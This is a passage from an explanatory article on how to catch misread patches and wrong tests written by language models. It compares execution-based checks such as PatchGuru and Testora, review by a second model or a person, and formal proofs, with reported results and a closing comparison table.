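2. From these and the surrounding code, the model writes a program with test inputs and assertions. The assertions state what should stay the same, what should change and what should be new. The model doesn't receive the diff at this step. The tool inserts the old and new versions of the function afterwards.
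3. The tool runs the program. If the program crashes, or an assertion about the old version fails, the model repairs the program.
4. If every assertion passes, the model makes the assertions more general and adds unusual inputs, and the tool runs the program again.
5. If an assertion about the new version fails, the model reviews the failure, this time with the diff. The tool issues a warning only if the model blames the patch and not the assertion.

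For a Python version of the loop patch, a good assertion would relate the two results:

```python
for a in [[1, 2, 3], [5], [0, 7]]:
    assert post_sum(a) == pre_sum(a) + a[-1]
```

Here `a[-1]` is the last element. A model that mistook the patch for an overflow fix might instead assert that small totals stay the same. That assertion would fail immediately, because the results for {1, 2, 3} are 3 and 6. The review in step 5 might then catch the misreading.

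The mistaken `long` patch is harder to catch. If the model asserted that both versions return 6 for {1, 2, 3}, the assertion would fail on the old version. PatchGuru treats the old version as correct apart from the described change, so it would attribute the failure to the model. The model might then change the expected result to 3.

PatchGuru can still find some incomplete patches that Testora misses. One pull request was meant to make the marshmallow library accept file addresses without a host name. The first assertions used addresses beginning with `file://` and passed. In step 4 the model tried `FILE:///etc/passwd`, which the patched code wrongly rejected. The old code rejected it too, so Testora had no difference to report.

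### What PatchGuru found, and its false alarms

Using GPT-5-mini, PatchGuru produced a working program for 336 of 400 pull requests to Keras, marshmallow, pandas and SciPy. It issued 39 warnings, of which 24 (62%) were correct. Testora issued 22 warnings on the same pull requests with the same model, of which 7 were correct. The two tools had only two of these findings in common.

A correct warning means that the code and the description disagree, and either may be wrong. In 17 cases the code had a bug. In the other 7 the code behaved acceptably, but the description was inaccurate.

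Eight of the 15 false alarms came from unrealistic inputs, such as invented objects or values that the rest of the library would never pass to the function. Two came from behaviour that depends on the computing environment. The researchers counted two more as false because they lacked the information to decide.

The remaining three came from wrong assertions. In two of these, the model correctly identified what the developer wanted but rejected it. In one, the developers wanted pandas to display an empty `frozenset`, a kind of Python set, as `frozenset({})`, but the model's assertion required `frozenset()`. That leaves at most one clear misreading of the developer's intention among the 11 false alarms attributed to unrealistic inputs or wrong assertions.

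Misreadings were probably more common before the review in step 5. Without it, the tool would have issued 195 warnings, and the researchers estimate that only 13% would have been correct. They inspected 20 of the 156 warnings the review dismissed, and 19 were false. Common causes included wrong assumptions about the old code and wrong claims about what must always hold.

Le-Cong and colleagues estimate that the review made them miss one real bug. If one in 20 of all the dismissed warnings were correct, however, they would have missed about eight. They sampled five warnings from each project, regardless of its total. This may explain the lower estimate, but 20 cases are too few to tell whether it does.

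The unusual inputs in step 4 mattered as well. Without that step, the tool found 12 bugs instead of 24.

### Adding guidance to the issue report

A description can also help correct a bad test. Filippelli and colleagues returned to 11 issues for which AssertFlip with GPT-5-mini had written a bad test. They added a sentence to each issue report that directed the model to the part it had got wrong, then ran the tool again. The additions were short, like the fuller commit messages in the Cleverest experiment.

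| Earlier failure | Issues | Correct test after the addition |
|---|---|---|
| wrong library call | 6 | 2 |
| wrong input or stand-in object | 2 | 2 |
| wrong assertion | 3 | 3 |

In the Astropy issue about file formats, the earlier test had accepted only an empty list. The new sentence told the model that its assertions should reflect all the formats the code could return. The model's next test accepted either an empty list or a list of valid formats. A similar sentence about Django's cookie settings didn't help, probably because the model needed to know how to configure the framework, but the sentence only told it to use the library properly.

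Even if the issues were a random sample, seven successes in 11 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 89%. The researchers also did not rerun the tool with the original reports, so some of the seven might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

The researchers had examined each failure before they wrote the guidance, and some of its sentences give away part of the answer. Someone who doesn't yet know that a test is wrong couldn't write those sentences. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can often correct a mistake once somebody has located it, but it doesn't provide a way to find the mistake.

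### Review by another model or a person

A second model can compare the test, the diff and the first model's explanation without running anything. It may flag that a test called `testLargeTotals` has little to do with a corrected loop bound, but it may also accept the first model's explanation that the change concerns overflow.

Le-Cong and colleagues tried the review function of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, also with GPT-5-mini. On the 24 pull requests where PatchGuru had found a problem, Codex issued 23 warnings. Twelve were correct, and it missed 12 of PatchGuru's findings. On 40 other pull requests, it issued 23 warnings, and 2 were correct.

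The comparison favours PatchGuru. The first group contains only cases it had solved, and the second only cases in which it had found nothing, so real problems were probably rarer in the second group. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, and a stronger reviewer would probably do better. Still, GPT-5-mini missed half of the problems that PatchGuru found by running the code when it reviewed the changes.

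Developers had missed the bugs too, having already accepted all 400 pull requests, including the 17 with a bug in the code. When the researchers reported the 12 bugs that were still present, the maintainers confirmed all of them and fixed 11. These figures don't show what share of bugs human reviewers miss, because nobody counted the ones they had caught earlier.

Someone who knows the project can better judge what a change is for. In the loop example, the maintainer would know whether the last element is a price or a checksum, which can't be determined from the diff or from running tests. But the reviewer has to check whether the test matches the purpose of the change, because a test based on a misreading can still compile, have a sensible name and pass.

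### Formal proof

A test covers the inputs that someone chose, while a formal proof can cover every input up to a stated limit. A model can write the proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. As Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025), it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points, where existing fuzz tests feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program finishes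 without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They apply to inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

These proofs leave relatively little room for a misreading, because they concern the compiled program itself and a tool derived the properties automatically from the fuzz tests, as OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains. But the absence of crashes is a weak property. Neither version of `sum` crashes on any array, so a proof of this kind would succeed for the old loop as well as the new one. The skipped number is a logic bug, which means it violates an unwritten rule about what the software should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

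To rule out the old loop, someone has to state the right property, for example that the result equals the sum of all the elements, with the usual wraparound. A model that believes the patch prevents an overflow might instead prove that the result always lies between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647. The checker would accept the proof, because the statement is true of every Java method that returns an `int`.

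*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a real case in which a faulty statement became provable. Researchers asked a model to translate the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct result is 45) into the proof language Lean. The model's translation required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a valid theorem.

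A model may also misread a program when translating it into a form suitable for proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite an experiment in which Claude was asked to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Its description passed every check, but it was essentially the standard version from the original Raft paper and reflected little of Etcd's code. GPT-5.2 made a similar error when its test for the string-counting program matched a more familiar program than the one in the prompt.

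Having another model review the formal statements reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty statements. The company Succinct had Claude formalise and prove results in cryptography. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct's account of the work, reports that most of the human effort went into the definitions and statements, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. They still found this much easier than checking the arguments by hand.

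Even a proof of the right property covers only part of a running system. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an account of a test that ran a verified program 105 million times. The tester found no memory errors in the application code but found two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

### The checks side by side

| Check | What it needs | Misreadings it can expose | Misreadings it lets through |
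|---|---|---|---|
| Running the test on both versions | the old and new code | those that lead to a pass-to-pass test | those that lead to a lucky input, or to a wrong patch with a matching test |
| Coverage | a tool that records which lines run | those that direct the test to the wrong part of the program | those whose tests still reach the changed lines |
| Mutants | a tool, and a version of the code known to be correct | those that lead to a poor input or a weak assertion | those that lead to a test asserting a fault already in the code |
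| Comparison with the stated intention | an accurate description and a way to run the code | those that contradict the description | those that the description itself suggests |
| A second model's review | a capable model that forms its own view of the change | those visible in the test, the diff or the explanation | those that both models share |
| Human review | someone who knows the project, and enough time | wrong beliefs about the purpose of the code | those that show only on unusual inputs |
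| Formal proof | a precise statement of the intended property | those that make the code violate that property | those that shape the property or the model of the program |
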